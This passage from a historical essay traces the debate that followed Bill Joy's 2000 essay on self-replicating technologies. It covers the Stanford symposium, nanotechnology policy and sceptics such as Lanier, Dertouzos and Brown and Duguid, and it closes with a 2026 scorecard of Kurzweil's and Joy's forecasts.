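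Markoff also quoted a sceptic. Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his job as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology and had always thought the next generation of it was the really different one. That is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but in the quoted remarks Myhrvold did not address self-replication, which Joy thought made the new technologies different. Markoff also noticed that Joy had just written a much more cheerful cover story for *Fortune*, "Digital Wonders". Joy explained that the *Fortune* article was about the next few years of the computer industry, whereas the *Wired* essay was about forces that would be harder to control.

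Joy appeared on NPR, CNN, *Charlie Rose*, *Good Morning America*, CNBC, Fox News and Canadian television between 13 and 17 March, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short article about the local celebrity. That Friday, within five days of publication, he and Kurzweil spent an hour together on NPR's *Science Friday*. Kurzweil's company announced the programme, and More (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Ray Kurzweil debates Bill Joy on NPR "Science Friday"*. By November Kurzweil was telling audiences that organisers very often paired the two men as optimist and pessimist. He called Joy's plan to relinquish broad areas of technology "basically totalitarian".

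Some people thought the whole thing was a publicity stunt. In *Joy, to the World*, a column subtitled "A techno-celebrity's childish manifesto", Postrel gave much of the credit to *Wired*, which she said had always had a genius for attracting attention. The magazine publicized the essay's influence, announcing in its introduction to readers' letters that members of Congress and President Clinton's inner circle had joined the debate, but it did not name any of them. In one of the letters, Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Sun Microsystems, supported Joy without committing the company to anything, writing that in view of Joy's record "maybe we all need to spend more time thinking about the issues".

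### Silicon Valley is not impressed

Three weeks after the essay appeared, Joy complained that his own industry had hardly responded. "Ordinary people seem more able to get the point," he told Chaudhry (2000) in *Valley to Bill Joy*, a Wired News report whose full headline portrays the Valley as snoring. The theologian Jennifer Cobb, who had worked in the industry for twenty years, blamed a gold-rush mentality, saying that people in Silicon Valley mostly wanted to build a company and take it public as fast as possible.

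This is probably largely true, but people with a financial interest can still have good arguments. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who devised the broadcast architecture, said that giving up the research would be foolish if other countries carried on. John Koza, who invented genetic programming (a way of evolving computer programs by selection), said that scientists had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s. Neither man said in these replies that the dangers were imaginary.

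Merkle also said that the existing market had worked pretty well so far and had not led to any major concerns. Other critics pointed out to Chaudhry that the market had not driven humanity to extinction. This is true, but it is weak evidence that the market is safe, because nobody would be left to discuss an economic system that had caused extinction.

Fatalism bothered Joy most. Moravec told Chaudhry that people would turn into robots, and that this was "both inevitable and desirable". Joy answered that people do not have to leave their moral choices to evolution. Moravec's two claims need separate arguments, since many inevitable things are bad and there is little point in recommending something that really is inevitable.

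### The Stanford symposium

By then Joy had faced several of these critics in person. On Saturday 1 April, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a free public symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, gave the main talks. Merkle, Koza, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly and the radio astronomer Frank Drake joined them on the panel. The announcement came through the Foresight Institute, and Engelbart (2000) forwarded it to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The institute's director, Christine Peterson, warned members that the discussion might get heated and asked them to help keep it friendly.

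Several people in the audience wrote accounts of the day, and Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* later directed readers to recordings. The written accounts don't always agree. Only The Integrity Papers gives a figure for the overflow crowd, 700 to 800 people.

Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel, but listeners differed on whom he had left out. One thought he had excluded the anti-technology movement. Another thought he had excluded people who believe that intelligence needs a biological brain. The Integrity Papers gives a similar account, in which he wanted to avoid arguing over whether machines could be conscious. The second version makes better sense, because Joy was one of the speakers. In that version, the symposium excluded Searle's objection from the start. The speakers disagreed about how soon intelligent machines would arrive,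 with Holland and Koza the most doubtful, and about whether people should want them.

Moravec spoke after Joy and answered him directly. In the recording, he compared the new technologies to dynamite, which anyone can learn to make and society has learned to live with. He expected an engineered disease to do considerable damage if somebody released it, but he thought a thousand times as many people would work to defeat it as had created it. He added that people might escape disease altogether by ceasing to be biological. He put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", because they could be developed on a small scale without special materials, and because even a slightly better process lets one company grow at another's expense.

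Moravec's comparison with dynamite is weaker than it sounds. He said that dynamite in effect reproduces itself because people pass on the recipe, but a recipe harms nobody until someone follows it, while a germ can spread without further help. His point about stopping the research is much better, because it follows from Joy's own premise that the work needs no large plants or rare materials. Moravec overstated the case when he went from "very hard to stop" to "essentially zero", but Joy never answered the difficulty well.

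Joy and Merkle sat next to each other and clashed several times. According to The Integrity Papers, Merkle argued that it was important to develop nanotechnology early because someone with a different view of the world might otherwise do so first. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and Merkle avoided the question. Merkle also asked whether the dangerous machines Joy had in mind used the broadcast architecture. This was the start of a serious reply, since a machine that carries no plans of its own cannot run wild, but hardly anyone in the room had heard of the idea, and one listener cringed at the question as a wisecrack. Spike Jones, who shared Merkle's enthusiasm for future technology, thought Merkle did far better than Joy. But he also thought Joy did an admirable job in front of a hostile audience, and might have persuaded more people if he had published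 the talk instead of the essay.

One audience member thought Joy had put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent. But Joy may only have been quoting Leslie and Kurzweil again, since Leslie's minimum was 30 per cent and Kurzweil's estimate implied an upper limit of 50 per cent.

The best-known story about the afternoon also comes from a single witness. The Integrity Papers reports that Kurzweil read out a fake press release in which Joy announced that he was ending all hardware and software development because it might harm the world. Everyone laughed except Joy. The joke referred to Joy's essay, in which he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his work if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine such a day. Less than half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive and that some caution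 was wise.

The writer thought this was a generous and rather late change of heart. That is believable, but Kurzweil conceded little, since his own book had already described the dangers. After the symposium, people crowded around Joy in the hallway for most of an hour.

### Pittsburgh, San Francisco and television

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh opened a new computer centre on 19 October 2000 with a one-day conference on whether computers would help or hinder people in building a good world by 2050. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes most of the speakers as true believers. But Raj Reddy, who founded the university's Robotics Institute, began by saying that none of Joy's, Kurzweil's or Moravec's predictions would come true.

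Kurzweil forecast machines as intelligent as people by 2030. He said that within fifty years, tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would send signals to neurons to create artificial sights, sounds and emotions. Joy took part through a recorded interview that people could query by typing questions into a computer. He asked whether anyone really wanted to make a robotic intelligence superior to humans. He also repeated his call for limits on dangerous technology, saying nobody would want everyone to have a nuclear weapon in the garage on a bad day.

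Arthur C. Clarke, speaking on video from Sri Lanka, thought the virtual reality Kurzweil promised would be so much more attractive than real life that people would stop making an effort, and that this "could well be the end of the human race". This could happen even if the technology worked as advertised, much as in Kaczynski's passage about people drifting into dependence on machines. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, was more worried about human beings, who he said were the villains more often than computers were. David Gelernter, whom Kaczynski had nearly killed, told the audience that people invent technology as naturally as birds fly.

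Joy's hardest evening may have been at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco in February 2001. Scheinin (2001), in *Guiding Science*, reports that about 200 people came to hear him debate five experts in fields from genetics to ethics. Joy described what relinquishment could require more bluntly than he had in his *Wired* essay. He said he could imagine letting someone suffer to protect the group, even if this meant forgoing a gene therapy that might save a child from cancer. He added that people had walked out when he said this before.

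Ken Culver, who worked on genetics for the drug company Novartis, asked whether people should give up understanding the human genome because of a speculative theory. When Joy said that he might forgo new treatments if they depended on risky research, Culver replied that everyone's health was at stake. Joy thought so too, since a plague would threaten everyone. Their actual disagreement was about how speculative the danger was, and Joy had brought some evidence. A month earlier, Australian scientists had announced that while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice, they had accidentally created a virus that killed the animals. The virus did not infect humans, but the case is close to the accident Joy feared most, in which well-meaning people cause a disaster.

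Culver also argued that bioterrorism had not happened despite all the talk about it. That was already doubtful, given Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts in Japan. In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had acted alone. If the FBI was right, one person carried out a biological attack, as Joy had feared, but he was an expert working in a government laboratory, and the disease did not spread from person to person.

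The roboticist Manuela Veloso made the same point as Kurzweil's fake press release, but directly to Joy. Robots needed the fast computers that Joy had helped to build, and she told him, "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory." Joy instead repeated his call for a scientists' oath. He also proposed making companies count the risks in their accounts and limiting free speech to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. The limit on speech was the most radical of these ideas, but Scheinin noted that none of the panel discussed it.

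Joy found more interest among religious people than among engineers. A rabbi had suggested to him that perhaps nanotechnology should be declared not kosher, and Joy told Scheinin that most people at his company did not think like that.

Kurzweil and Joy met again on 7 December 2001 to record a discussion for the Hoover Institution's television programme. They were the only guests. Kurzweil said that other panellists usually used up the time disputing whether the technologies were feasible, but this discussion could go straight to whether people should embrace such a future or try to stop it. The recording took place twelve weeks after the attacks of 11 September and a few weeks after the anthrax letters, but the institution's description of the programme does not mention terrorism.

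### What happened to nanotechnology policy

Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme to coordinate and increase federal research spending, in a speech at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000, more than seven weeks before Joy's essay appeared. He gave examples of what the research might produce, none of which needs an assembler: very strong, light materials, a device the size of a sugar cube that could store all the information in the Library of Congress, and tests that could find a tumour only a few cells across.

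Joy's essay got officials' attention. In September 2000 the National Science Foundation held a workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology, and the published report included Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy. Federal spending on nanotechnology still rose, from about $270 million in 2000 to more than $860 million in 2003.

In April 2003 Kurzweil testified before the House Science Committee, which was considering a bill to make the programme permanent. He told its members that nanotechnology was inevitable and, using Joy's word, repeated his case against "relinquishing" the whole field. Peterson, who like Kurzweil believed in assemblers, also testified.

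President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and did not require researchers to give up any line of work. But it called for a study of responsible development that would cover self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. These were recognisably Joy's concerns, but he can't be given all the credit for their inclusion. The Foresight Institute had been discussing the same dangers for years, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a murderous swarm of tiny robots, had come out in November 2002.

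The Act was less favorable to Drexler. The House had wanted a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Chemists were already doing this.

Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, suggests that Joy may be partly responsible for this neglect. He writes that the initiative was originally promoted as a way to pursue Drexler's kind of nanotechnology but never did so, "possibly" because of the dangers Joy had described. He offers no evidence for the connection, and the dates count against its simplest form, since Clinton's examples were already ordinary before anyone had read the essay. Smalley, who thought assemblers were impossible, was also among the initiative's most prominent scientific supporters,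 and officials who believed him already had a reason not to fund Drexler.

Joy's essay may well have helped to keep money away from assemblers, though indirectly. Drexler argued in 2004 that researchers had stretched the word "nanotechnology" to cover almost any work on very small things, then tried to exclude his own ideas from it, partly because they feared that public alarm would threaten their funding. Joy had done as much as anyone to cause that alarm. If Drexler was right, the essay made assemblers embarrassing rather than persuading anyone that they were too dangerous to build. Joy is unlikely to have wanted this outcome, because officials who dismiss a technology as impossible also have no reason to pay for inspectors or defences.

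### How people have used the essay since

Joy left Sun in September 2003 and looked back on the essay in an interview with Reiss, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, published that December. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* highlighted his remark that the technologies would not stop themselves, so people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start". The institute, which existed to promote nanotechnology, commented that this sounded right. Joy's remark is surprisingly close to what Merkle had said at Stanford about getting there first, although Joy still wanted to restrict what the bad guys could read.

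People have rediscovered the essay every few years since. Pethokoukis wrote about it in 2024, after Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had posted about it on X. Pethokoukis, an enthusiast for economic growth, treats the essay as the symbolic moment when America turned from optimism to gloom. He points out that Joy's nanomachines remain science fiction and that gene editing so far looks more promising than frightening. He also says that conspiracy theorists now cite the essay alongside Kaczynski's manifesto. The essay is a good symbol of the turn, since it came out within days of the Nasdaq's peak, but it is much less convincing as a cause. The share crash, the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008 would have made Americans gloomier even if Joy had written nothing.

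The most prominent recent use of Joy's essay comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger from AI in 2026 than in 2023, even though politicians had become more interested in AI's opportunities. He complained that some earlier warnings had sounded like religion or science fiction, and asked for a sober discussion based on facts. Yet he headed his section on destructive misuse "A surprising and terrible empowerment", which echoes one of the most dramatic sentences in Joy's essay, as the blogger madplay noticed in *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*.

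In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Joy's readers had mostly preferred his warnings to his remedies. Veloso's challenge applies more strongly to Amodei than it did to Joy, because Anthropic develops AI itself, whereas Sun only made the computers.

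## What did those who doubted both men argue?

Merkle, Moravec and Veloso argued with Joy about what people should do with powerful technology. Other critics thought Joy and Kurzweil were both wrong to expect the technology at all, or to expect it so soon. Searle had denied that running a program could make a machine conscious, and Smalley had denied that assemblers could work. The remaining doubters mostly had broader objections about chips, software and society.

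### Faster is not smarter

Michael Dertouzos directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. In *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), his column in MIT Technology Review, he wrote that chips would not become intelligent, "let alone lead to self-replication", just because they were getting faster. He added that people don't get any brighter by moving their arms faster. He saw no research that would supply the missing intelligence, and he wanted evidence of danger before stopping anything.

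Dertouzos also thought people were bad at guessing what a technology would be used for. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. The American defence research agency paid for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors could share machines instead of buying their own. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which had not been the aim. Dertouzos doubted that people could judge even old inventions such as the car, so he thought they had no hope of choosing in advance which ones to give up.

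The examples are good, but they don't support going ahead, because people who can't foresee a technology's benefits can't foresee its harms either. Dertouzos wanted people to stay ready to stop when danger was imminent, but they might have very little warning of an engineered germ.

*Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* continued the argument in the same magazine. Kurzweil called Dertouzos shortsighted and described a recent conversation with someone who spoke only German, using software that translated both sides aloud, which had been impossible a few years earlier. He also pointed out that a thing can copy itself without being intelligent, as software viruses do. This was his better point, because it means Joy could have been right about germs even if Dertouzos was right about intelligence.

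Dertouzos answered that his own laboratory's speech systems worked only on narrow subjects, such as the weather or airline bookings, and that calling them intelligent was an exaggeration. He now said that nobody had a basis for claiming that machine intelligence would or would not arrive. That was a reasonable view in 2000, but it isn't a reason to wait, since people often take precautions against things that may never happen.

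He was less convincing about misuse. He thought the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same through history. But a murderer with a knife and a murderer with a contagious disease count equally in that ratio, and Joy was worried about how much damage each one could do.

Dertouzos died in 2001, and later events have counted against his remark about chips. Modern AI relies on neural networks, an old idea that worked far better once computers were fast enough to train them on enormous amounts of data. Researchers also needed better designs, but faster computers supplied much of what had been missing. By 2026 AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

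### Why Kurzweil took Joy's side

Dertouzos agreed with Kurzweil about policy, rejecting relinquishment and accepting Kurzweil's safeguards, including ethical guidelines and regulators, as partial remedies. Kurzweil nevertheless defended Joy against him and many other sceptics.

Kurzweil had good reason to defend Joy's warnings, because his own hopes depended on the same machines. If nobody could build tiny self-copying robots, they could neither destroy the biosphere nor repair anyone's arteries. Critics who called Joy's disasters technically impossible were therefore usually dismissing Kurzweil's cures as well. Kurzweil also said that he had helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention, so he was partly defending his own warnings.

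The dispute involved two separate questions, which the usual description of optimist against pessimist obscured. Kurzweil and Joy agreed about what was likely to happen, and Dertouzos disagreed with them both. Kurzweil and Dertouzos both opposed Joy on giving up the research, but for incompatible reasons. Dertouzos thought the danger might be imaginary, while Kurzweil thought it was real and that only further technology could contain it. Even if the opponents of relinquishment won the argument against Joy, they could still disagree about whether anyone needed to build defences.

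### Software that does not keep up

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician who pioneered virtual reality, accepted the forecasts for hardware. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, which was also Joy's estimate. But he said programs hardly improved as the machines got faster, and he called this the "Great Shame" of computer science. *Wired* published the manifesto in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*.

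Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. In about 1990 it took an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, it had to run overnight. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the amount of data. Suppose the new laptop was 100 times as fast and held 100 times as many files. If the work grew with the square of the number of files, there would be 10,000 times as much to do, and the faster machine would take 100 times as long. Another reason is that the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them, which created a bottleneck.

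He also blamed brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so one small error can stop a large program. Programmers build on old code that they can't easily replace, and they rarely have time to make things easier for the next programmer. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these problems without new ideas. Some of his colleagues hoped that programs would evolve on their own, but he noted that things that change quickly, in computers and in nature, seem unable to change very much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

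Lanier concluded that bad software was humanity's best insurance. He joked that a Windows crash would save us just as a race of superintelligent robots was about to consume everyone. More seriously, he thought that designing and thoroughly checking changes to living cells would remain slow and expensive, which would keep the engineered plagues Joy feared expensive too. He expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone worked at keeping the computers running. Lanier himself feared that only the very rich would be able to afford near immortality, and that they would become almost a separate species.

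In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that software was also improving exponentially, but more slowly than hardware. A speech-recognition program that cost $5,000 in 1985 recognized 1,000 words, while a $50 program in 2001 recognized 100,000. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years and the price-performance of processors about every year.

These figures support much of Lanier's argument. Between 2001 and 2030, when Kurzweil expected software to reach the human level, productivity would grow about thirtyfold, while hardware would improve about 500 million times. Thirty times as much ordinary programming would hardly produce a mind. Kurzweil knew this and still relied on the two methods in his book, copying the brain and training neural networks. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen brain regions that process sound,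 and programs that learn from examples can become more complex without becoming more brittle. Kurzweil pointed out that the genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it gives rise to a brain with 100 trillion connections. Most of the detail must come from chance and experience, so nobody would have to program it all by hand.

Kurzweil was largely right about learning but much less right about copying the brain. The language models of the 2020s learned mostly from text and computer code, and building them did not require a detailed brain scan. They also handle misspelled and badly worded requests well, which the programs Lanier complained about could not have done. Lanier had said that something unforeseen would have to happen, so his diagnosis of ordinary software has held up better than the conclusion people drew from it.

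He also argued that whenever a machine seemed intelligent, people might have lowered their own standards to suit it, as Americans do when they take out loans they don't need just to raise their credit scores. This is a useful warning about chatbots, but lenient judgment can't explain how a computer produces a mathematical proof that another computer has checked line by line.

Of the doubters' arguments, the idea that bad software would protect us has held up worst. A bug may stop a robot, but it may also let an attacker into a hospital's computers. And a germ doesn't need any software once somebody has made it.

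### Trends that end somewhere else

*Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000) attacked the use of trends more generally. Dinosaurs kept growing larger, Lanier wrote, and a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted that their descendants would stand on tiptoe and touch the moon. Kurzweil answered that greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper and faster computing is always an advantage. His answer explains why people would want better computers, but not why it would remain possible to make them.

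Lanier's better example was a 1966 prediction in *Time* magazine that by 2000 nobody in America would have to work for a living, and every citizen would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 money. Lanier pointed out that technology and productivity did keep growing, much as *Time* had assumed, yet people went on working. He suggested several reasons, including unequal wealth and a work ethic embedded in law and habit. So a forecaster can be right about the trend and still be wrong about how people will live, which is a problem for Kurzweil's confidence that the benefits will reach everyone. Kurzweil replied that these technologies quickly become almost free. That was a fair description of computers and the Web, but not of houses or medical care.

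### Whether and when

George Gilder, whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together, and the writer Richard Vigilante thought the dangers Joy described were unfeasible. Kurzweil again defended the scenarios while rejecting the ban. Gilder and Vigilante's doubt still looks justified for nanotechnology. Kurzweil had told Dertouzos that specialists expected self-replicating nanomachines in the 2020s, if not sooner, but nobody has come close to building one. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, Ball treats the field's unkept promises as a warning against Silicon Valley's "magical thinking". But anyone who dismisses all of Joy's dangers must also dismiss engineered diseases, which have become easier to imagine since 2000.

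The oldest argument for caution about dates was that earlier forecasts had failed. Scientific American recalled that in 1965 Herbert Simon had predicted machines able to do any human job by 1985. John Holland, speaking at Stanford, was highly sceptical of Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions and thought researchers still understood too little. David Gelernter argued at the Carnegie Mellon conference that no computer would think until somebody worked out how to make it hallucinate. He did not mean the confident mistakes of language models, which engineers now call hallucinations.

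These doubts were sensible, but a poor record shows only that forecasters are unreliable, and their next error could be in either direction. Holland's point about understanding seemed especially strong, because engineers usually have to understand a thing before they can build it. Large neural networks are a partial exception, because their makers understand the training process well but still understand rather little of what happens inside the finished network.

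Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon had a different objection. He doubted that society would be willing to spend billions of dollars on robots that exceeded human abilities. He did extrapolate from hardware trends himself, and predicted that storing a recording of everything a person ever said and did would one day cost less than a pizza. He was clearly wrong about the spending. The largest American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. A few companies and their investors were enough to fund this, and society as a whole never made the decision.

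### Leaving society out

Reddy mentioned society in passing, but John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, made it the centre of their reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They wrote that Joy saw technology rushing towards society but saw no controls on it. They thought governments, courts, markets, professional networks and protest movements already acted as controls. They accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that they treated every step after the first as trivial.

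Brown and Duguid (2001) gave fuller evidence in *Don't Count Society Out*. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, predicted that uranium would soon heat and light every home and that a power plant the size of a typewriter would drive the family car. He admitted that nobody had worked any of this out, but called what remained "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts forecast about 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were around 100 when Brown and Duguid wrote. Accidents, protests, regulators and competition from coal and gas had all helped to slow the industry.

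The missing power stations are better evidence of social restraint than Langer's little reactor, because engineers knew how to build them. The reactor failed mainly because of physics, since people need heavy shielding from a working reactor. Robert Oppenheimer had said in 1945 that cars and aeroplanes would not run on nuclear power.

Genetically modified crops were their most recent example. In the late 1990s the industry had looked unstoppable. Then Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, shoppers boycotted modified food, and farmers tore up crops that they feared nobody would buy. An engineered corn called StarLink had earned its maker less than $1 million in licences, but contaminated harvests were costing the company hundreds of millions. In January 2001 one supporter of the industry declared food biotechnology dead. That was also a hasty extrapolation. Farmers now plant modified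 crops on around 200 million hectares, several times as much as in 2000, though public resistance has kept them out of most of Europe.

Brown and Duguid applied the same reasoning to self-replication. Thomas Malthus had predicted in 1798 that population would double every 25 years while food supplies grew by only a fixed amount. After 200 years there would be 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. In fact the population grew about sixfold, and farming kept up. Nothing copies itself in isolation, they argued, so society can limit a replicator by controlling its surroundings, as it did with germs through sewers, hand-washing and health laws. Artificial replicators would begin weak and dependent on special conditions. Even a natural virus that is too efficient will kill its hosts and die out with them.

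This argument is sound for nanomachines, and Drexler later proposed factories along the same lines. It is less reassuring about disease, because a virus that kills slowly can infect many people first, as HIV does, and a terrorist would not care whether the germ survived the epidemic.

Joy could also have answered that nuclear power is a misleading example. Power stations are enormous, expensive and easy for protesters and regulators to find. He feared genetics and nanotechnology because they need no such plants. Boycotts have a similar limit, since they can deter a company that needs customers but not a murderer. Society was also much better at restraining nuclear power than nuclear weapons, of which the world had more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s.

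Brown and Duguid were responding to Joy, but their argument counts at least as much against Kurzweil. If protesters and regulators can drastically slow a technology, its progress isn't a law of nature, and restraint of the kind Joy wanted is less hopeless than Kurzweil claimed. Brown and Duguid suggested as much when they called for new institutions to match the new technologies and compared Joy to prophets whose warnings lead people to prevent what they foretold. They mainly objected to Joy's remedy, which in their view left too much to the consciences of individual scientists. They also worried that an exaggerated threat would make people treat civil liberties as a luxury, much as Malthus's arithmetic had helped to justify harsh laws against the poor.

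Their arguments were least successful on AI. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a 2000 conference at MIT where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. They expected artificial life to remain mostly a metaphor until it could, among other things, enter a debate or take a class. Language models can now do both quite well. So far AI has spread much more like the Web than like nuclear power, and society has done little to slow it.

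### Kevin Kelly and the middle way

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, accepted that people would make intelligent machines but doubted that the machines would replace anyone. At the Stanford symposium in April 2000, he said that replacement is rare in nature, because a new species usually finds a new niche instead of taking over an occupied one. He expected AIs to be more like artificial aliens than artificial people. Calculators are already better than everyone at arithmetic, and nobody feels threatened by them. Like Moravec, he thought of robots as children, but he stressed that parents have to teach children good values before letting them go.

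Kelly also calculated that civilisation was about 400 generations old, and said that if people turned into robots by 2100, theirs would be the shortest lifespan of any species. But he was counting only from the first cities, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations. His point about niches is better, though humans are a serious exception, having wiped out many animal species by hunting them or taking their land. The calculator is harmless because it does only one thing and has no goals, but companies are now trying to build AI that can do nearly every job, which would leave fewer separate niches for people.

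Kelly's view had changed little by September 2026, when Gilman (2026) described a conversation with him in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*. Kelly complained that people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone: "There's like nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me." He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects life to improve slowly and unevenly, with new problems at each step. He said paradise would bore him because there would be nothing left to do.

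This complaint is fair about much of the talk, including the most dramatic parts of Joy's essay and Kurzweil's book. It is less fair to the more careful warnings, since a danger can't be dismissed just because it is extreme. Gilman also mentions Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who had just put the chance of human extinction within the decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone who gives that estimate may still think a middling outcome is the most likely one.

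Kelly also argued that people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect. Language was one, he said, but no caveman noticed it beginning. Because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before take-off, he thought the AI singularity would always seem about to happen. He is right that the curve has the same shape everywhere, but machines that improve exponentially still pass real thresholds, such as being able to design their successors. Nobody would need hindsight to notice the hard takeoff that Vinge thought might last less than 100 hours. If the change is slow enough for Kelly to be right, people will have to take precautions before they can be sure it has begun.

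## Which predictions had come true by the end of 2026?

By December 2026, progress in machine intelligence was much closer to the schedules Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy had predicted than most experts would have believed in 2000. Nanotechnology, cheap computing and life extension had fallen well short. Kurzweil and Joy both expected these fields to advance more or less together, so this uneven progress counts against both.

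The table lists forecasts specific enough to check. It starts with forecasts about what people would be able to do and ends with forecasts about the good or harm that would result, because a technology can arrive on time without making anyone healthier.

| Type | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open; AI beats experts at some tasks |
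| Capability | Kurzweil | A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations a second | 2009 | True, if a graphics card counts |
| Capability | Kurzweil | People dictate most of what they write | 2009 | False; most people still type |
| Capability | Kurzweil | Telephones translate speech | 2009 | Barely true that year, ordinary now |
| Capability | Kurzweil | $4,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2019 | False, and still false |
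| Capability | Kurzweil | A booth adds a fully convincing sense of touch to virtual reality | 2019 | False, and still false |
| Capability | Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | True of short tests; a stricter one is open |
| Capability | Joy | Molecular electronics becomes enormously lucrative | about 2010 | False |
| Capability | Joy | The breakthrough to assemblers | about 2020 | False |
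| Capability | Joy | Computers a million times as powerful as in 2000 | 2030 | Open; about 50,000 times on one measure |
| Capability | Joy | An intelligent robot is possible | 2030 | Open; robots do narrow factory jobs |
| Benefit | Kurzweil | Bioengineered treatments reduce the toll of cancer and heart disease | 2009 | Partly true |
| Benefit | Kurzweil | Life expectancy passes 100 | 2019 | False; about 73 worldwide |
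| Benefit | Kurzweil | Many paralysed people walk with nerve stimulation and robotic supports | 2019 | False; a small number do |
| Harm | Kurzweil | Engineered germs are the greatest threat to American security | 2009 | False; the intelligence director named the economic crisis |

Joy is missing from the last four rows because he gave dates for the machines but not for the disasters. The closest he came was in 2006, when he said he did not expect extinction this century, which nobody can check until 2100. Kurzweil deserves credit for making predictions that were much easier to prove wrong.

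### Computing power

Joy did not say how to measure his millionfold gain. One common measure is the largest number of 32-bit additions and multiplications a machine can do in a second. A typical personal computer in 2000 could do about 2 billion. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a video-game graphics card released in January 2025, can do about 105 trillion, or 52,000 times as many. Joy's pace of one doubling every 18 months would have produced a gain of about 230,000-fold by December 2026.

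The comparison makes Joy's prediction look too accurate for some programs, because a graphics card only speeds up work that divides into thousands of parts. A program that has to take one step after another has gained far less, since processor clocks run only about ten times as fast as they did in 2000. The comparison also understates the gain for neural networks, which work well with very rough numbers. The same card does about 1,700 trillion calculations a second on 4-bit numbers. By that standard, the millionfold increase Joy predicted has nearly happened, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and the old computer calculated much more precisely.

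Kurzweil's curves are easier to check because he gave prices. He started from 2 billion calculations a second for $2,000 in 1997 and projected that the figure would double every year. Twenty-eight years later, Nvidia's RTX 5090, with a list price of $1,999, performed about 52,000 times as many calculations a second, which is one doubling every 21 months. Doubling every year would have given a gain of 268 million times. Progress has also slowed. Between Nvidia's best gaming card of 2018 and the RTX 5090, calculations per dollar, adjusted for inflation, doubled about every two and a half years.

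The slowdown is worse for Kurzweil's theory than the missed targets are. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) described the growth in computing per dollar as perfectly smooth and "doubly exponential", and said it had held steady for 110 years. The doubling time should therefore have kept shrinking, but it has lengthened. Kurzweil had counted on transistors becoming faster as well as smaller, but from about 2005 engineers could not make them much faster without overheating the chips.

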